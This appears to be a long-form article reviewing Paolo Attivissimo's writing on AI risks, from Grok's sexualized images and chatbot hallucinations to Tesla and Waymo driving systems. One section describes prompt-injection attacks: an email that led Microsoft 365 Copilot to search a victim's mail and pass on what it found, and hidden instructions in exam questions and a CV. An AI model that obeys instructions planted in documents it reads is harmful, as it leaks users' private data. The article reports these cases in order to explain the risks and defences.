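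Those limits had a large effect on X itself. In late December, about half of the Grok images in a sample of 20,000 showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), but Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures. Nine Reuters reporters later tested the chatbot and found it would still make sexualized images of people without their consent, even when told that the subjects were vulnerable or would feel humiliated.

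So a company can prevent a great deal of abuse by changing its own service, though this one did so only after public outrage. Biscuolo's argument is still partly right, because nobody needed to license X's users or stop them from studying the software. His argument is also stronger for programs that people run at home, which Attivissimo had said no company filter could control. But Biscuolo opposed restrictions on tools in general, and in Grok's case restricting the tool reduced the abuse after threatening the users had failed to stop it.

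Alemagna's fear of governments is harder to test. The Turin police did post a picture that somebody had altered with AI, but that is far from framing an opponent. If everybody can forge evidence, as his remedy would allow, courts and the public may indeed stop trusting what a government fabricates. But he did not mention that they would have just as much reason to distrust genuine photographs, which human rights activists need to document what governments do.

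## Chatbots, self-driving cars and claims about what AI can do

Attivissimo has also warned people who use AI in good faith but trust it too much. Attivissimo (2023) wrote *ChatGPT e minori* ("ChatGPT and minors") for parents in issue 8 of that year's *La Borsa della Spesa*. He thought ChatGPT, Bard, Microsoft Copilot and Snapchat's My AI had great potential for creativity and for learning tailored to each child. But he warned that they were often imperfect, and that a child who used them without preparation or supervision could come across dangerous material.

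### Children and chatbots

Attivissimo reported that the paid version of ChatGPT gave dangerous instructions without checking the user's age. The free version could give explicit and sometimes misleading answers about sex, medicines and alcohol, with only mild advice to be careful, and could end up defending racist arguments. He called chatbots "all too willing assistants, not babysitters" (in translation) and recommended that parents talk to their children about the benefits and risks and try the programs with them, because some were much safer than others.

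OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has since introduced parental controls. It released them in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with the chatbot. Parents can limit sensitive content and set hours of use, but only after linking their account to the child's. The controls therefore mostly help families who already supervise their children, and Attivissimo's advice is still useful to other families.

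The column also covers stereotypes in synthetic images. When asked for a portrait of a woman, the generators almost always made her white, young, thin and attractive, with perfect skin. Their pictures of men and of people in authority followed similar clichés. Attivissimo blamed developers' often unconscious prejudices and training data that were incomplete or overrepresented some groups.

Developers can correct for such data, but sometimes do so badly. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got a racially diverse group. Attivissimo's explanation was reasonable for the generators he described, but pictures from later generators may reflect deliberate correction as much as the data. He discussed training data here only as a source of bias and did not address whether developers had permission to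 use it.

### Invented facts

Attivissimo also warned parents that chatbots hallucinated, often about historical events, news or people, and sounded authoritative when they did. He therefore advised against using chatbots for homework or trusting their results, although he thought the flaw could be an excellent opportunity to teach critical thinking.

The advice about homework is more dated than the rest. The best chatbots of late 2026 rarely get an ordinary school exercise wrong, so a pupil who copies the answer will probably hand in correct work. The better objection now is that the pupil learns little from copying. Invented facts are still a problem on obscure subjects, and for anyone responsible for getting the details right.

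Attivissimo wrote his warning for parents, but professionals such as lawyers evidently needed it too. AteneoWeb's *Il Tribunale di Firenze 'grazia' la citazione di sentenze inventate da Chatgpt* (2025) describes a trademark dispute in Florence in which one side cited court rulings that ChatGPT had invented. The other side noticed and asked the court to penalise its opponent for abusing the proceedings, but the court did not. A lawyer can look up a ruling in a few minutes, so the mistake was easy to prevent.

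In 2023 a careful parent could still keep a child away from chatbots, but Google has since put AI-written answers above its ordinary search results, in a box called AI Overview. L'Indipendente's *Google è stato riconosciuto responsabile degli errori di AI Overview* (2026) explains that the box is attractive because users no longer have to open and compare several links. Without that comparison, they also lose a chance to notice errors.

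TecnoAndroid's *Google AI Overview milioni di fake news ogni ora* gives an estimated accuracy of about 91% for AI Overviews and warns of millions of wrong answers an hour. The second figure is plausible, since Google has reported more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If only one in ten produced an AI Overview, a 9% error rate would mean about five million wrong answers an hour. But the error rate depends heavily on which questions the testers choose, and a wrong date in a film's history does less harm than a wrong dose of medicine.

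Attivissimo's column leaves the checking to parents and children. In June 2026 L'Indipendente reported that Google was responsible for AI Overview's errors. If other companies have to accept the same responsibility, they will have a financial reason to prevent mistakes that users can't be expected to catch.

### Assistants with access to private data

Chatbots can mislead their users, and those that can open a user's email can also leak it. Attivissimo devoted his episode of 5 November 2024 to the danger of such leaks. Alberto Cammozzo reposted the script on the Nexa list, and Nexa's *Rubare dati con l'intelligenza artificiale è facile, se si ha fantasia* (2024) ("Stealing data with AI is easy, if you have imagination") includes a reply that corrects the script.

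The security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to take control of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, by sending the victim an email. When the victim asked Copilot to summarise the email, Copilot treated part of it as instructions. An attacker could use this to make Copilot search the victim's mail, for example for sales figures or security codes, and pass on what it found, while the victim noticed almost nothing. Rehberger told Microsoft in January 2024, and the company blocked the attack before he published it.

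Security researchers call this flaw prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the document it is given to read as one sequence of text. Developers can label the two parts and train the model to follow only the request, but this training is imperfect, and the model can still follow instructions in the document. Cammozzo compared this to the macro viruses that once spread through Word documents, because in both cases a program follows instructions contained in a document.

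The comparison is good, but the remedy for macros wouldn't work for AI assistants. Microsoft could block macros in files from the internet because most people can read a document without them, but an assistant that no longer follows written instructions is useless. Attivissimo quoted the programmer Simon Willison as saying that language models are gullible by definition, that people need them to stay that way, and that there was no way at the time to tell good instructions from bad ones.

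Some uses of the flaw are harmless. Attivissimo described teachers who hide an instruction in an exam question, so that a student who pastes the question into a chatbot hands in an essay containing the words "Frankenstein" and "banana". The engineer Daniel Feldman hid an instruction in a picture of his CV, and ChatGPT followed it and recommended hiring him. Attivissimo said a recruiter might mistake that recommendation for the result of a complex assessment.

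Attivissimo made two mistakes in the episode. He told listeners that Copilot had almost complete access to the data on the victim's computer, but it works with what the user can open in Microsoft 365, such as email, shared documents and chats. That is narrower, though for many office workers it includes most of what a thief would want. He also dated a similar experiment, by the researcher Riley Goodside, to October 2024. Giovanni Biscuolo replied on the Nexa list that it took place in October 2023. He linked to the article with Willison's comment, which was from the same month, so Attivissimo had presented a year-old judgement as current.

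The judgement was still correct. Biscuolo quoted Rehberger's report that prompt injection was still possible after the fix and that Microsoft had not explained what it had changed. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed another flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which did not require the victim to click on anything. Microsoft fixed that one too. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers might never eliminate prompt injection completely.

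Attivissimo exaggerated when he said that these assistants blindly execute any command from anyone. Newer models refuse many such commands, and some assistants ask for confirmation before a sensitive action. But attackers can try many times, and assistants in 2026 have permission to do much more than summarise email.

He advised against rushing to give AI full access to personal and work data, and recommended using it in isolated, restricted environments. This is sound advice because it limits the damage from an attack even when the model fails to detect it. He did not discuss the drawback that an assistant without access to a mailbox can't do what people want it for, such as summarising their mail. A sensible compromise is to let an assistant read private data, read material from strangers, or send things out, but not all three at once.

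### Cars with and without a driver

Attivissimo advised parents to supervise a system that usually works. Tesla requires the same of its drivers, but its product names make this harder to understand. "Autopilot" suggests a car that drives itself on the motorway, and "Full Self-Driving" implies even greater autonomy. According to Surf Wiki's *Tesla Autopilot*, both were Level 2 systems in February 2026 on the engineering association SAE International's scale.

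At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's basic Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a suitable distance from the traffic ahead. Full Self-Driving adds parking and navigation on nearly all roads, and Tesla now puts "(Supervised)" after the name. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed the two systems deceptively.

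The products are not bad, though their names oversold them. The magazine *MotorTrend* called Full Self-Driving the best driver-assistance system on the market in January 2026. Its quality also creates a danger, because a driver who has watched the car drive correctly for months will find it hard to stay alert for the one time it does not. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating whether the system fails to detect vehicles and obstacles in poor visibility. Motorionline reported that 3.2 million cars could be recalled.

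The Netherlands was the first EU country to approve the supervised system. Ahead of an EU vote scheduled for 6 October 2026, Tesla announced that European drivers using it had 4.1 times fewer accidents than those driving manually, Motorionline reported, which would be a reduction of about 76%. But a human was supervising the software, so the figure doesn't measure the safety of the software alone. The comparison is also fair only if both groups drove on similar roads and in similar weather, and drivers may turn the system off when conditions are difficult.

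Waymo's taxis have no driver, so a passenger's inattention can't cause a crash. Attivissimo covered their most visible failure in his episode on the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. According to the episode's description on Rephonic, a great many of the taxis stopped suddenly in streets and junctions and contributed greatly to the traffic jams.

The blackout began on 20 December with a fire at an electrical substation, and a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars should treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (Nusca, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that the scale of the outage made some cars stay still longer than usual.

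KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports a fuller account from a hearing in March 2026. At dark junctions, many cars asked a remote operator for guidance and stood still until they got it. More than 1,500 of them stopped for two minutes or longer. Waymo had 70 remote operators, some in the Philippines, for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. Even if all 70 had been on duty and shared the work equally, each would have had more than 20 stalled cars to deal with.

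Emergency services also had trouble getting through. One dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's special line for first responders. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved vehicles 62 times, and first responders moved two themselves. This supports Attivissimo's account, although failed traffic lights in a third of the city would have caused jams even without the taxis. Nobody at the hearing distinguished the delays caused by the taxis from those caused by the lights.

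Waymo's defenders asked whether a car was so wrong to play safe when the infrastructure failed, since human drivers also behave badly at dark junctions. The company said its cars had crossed 7,000 such junctions without incident. It also claims that they have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. This figure comes from Waymo itself, but it measures the most important kind of harm.

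Both sides can be right because the blackout was a different kind of failure from a crash. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, while a fleet that runs the same software and relies on the same operators can stop all at once. The accident rate doesn't measure that risk, or the harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stationary taxi. The day before the hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

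Waymo has since updated the whole fleet to handle dark junctions better and changed how it responds to power cuts. At the hearing, it would not say how many extra staff it had hired or promise to connect its software to the city's warnings to avoid an area. A California law gave operators of driverless cars until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. Attivissimo's episode describes the fleet as it was in December 2025, and the software that stalled then is no longer in use.

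### What he says about AI in general

In May 2026, Attivissimo was a guest on an edition of *Millevoci* about lesser-known facts that should make people think about how they use AI. RSI's summary also calls AI "applied computing" or, more simply, "machines that learn" (in translation). Those are the programme's words and may not be his, though he had made a related remark in the Copilot episode, where he said that artificial intelligences, despite their name, do not know that it is risky to follow a stranger's instructions.

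"Machines that learn" is plainer, but it can mislead too, because most of the learning happens before release and not while people use the product. A better name is also little help in understanding what a system can do. That May, Italian academics called in an open letter for a "realistic" view of AI and invited computer scientists to explain exactly what these technologies are and are not. In Nexa's *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, a critic found this aim obvious and too limited. The objection is reasonable, because "predicting the next fragment of text" describes both the chatbots of 2023, which made mistakes in school arithmetic, and those of 2026, which prove new theorems.

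Attivissimo comes close to claiming that companies oversell AI products, which is separate from claiming that people trust them too much or that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. But he mostly criticises the buyers. Nexa's *Gli orrori annunciati dell'IA diventano realtà. Come reagire?* (2023) records that, at the start of the June 2023 episode, he described many entrepreneurs' boundless enthusiasm for cutting costs by replacing people with "new digital servants" (in translation). At the Bellinzona debate in March 2024, he accused companies and news organisations of a "feverish infatuation" (in translation) with AI, which he said they saw as a way to cut staff rather than to serve the public better.

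The debate followed a school competition format with two opposing sides, so he may have put this more strongly than he would elsewhere. In its account of the evening, SSR.CORSI notes that the number of journalists in Switzerland had roughly halved in 15 years. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused it, but the decline suggests that publishers under financial pressure will use a cheaper tool when they get one.

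This complaint is in some tension with the idea that AI is mostly hype. If AI could not do the work, employers who replaced their staff with it would soon have to hire them back. As AI becomes more capable, the claim that it is oversold gets weaker and the worry about jobs gets stronger. Progress since 2024 has weakened the case made by Attivissimo's opponent, Alessandro Trivilini, more than Attivissimo's. SSR.CORSI quotes Trivilini's assurance that AI would not replace people in work that requires creativity, empathy or emotions, because it has none. But employers care about the result, and programs now produce publishable images and original mathematics whether or not they have anything like human creativity.

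Attivissimo states the second claim, about excessive trust, much more directly, in his advice on homework, supervising children and access to private data. The claim still applies as systems improve, because people have less reason to check each answer when errors are rarer, and the remaining errors are harder to notice. On the third claim, no text has been found in which he says whether he thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, and his criticism of current products is compatible with either answer.
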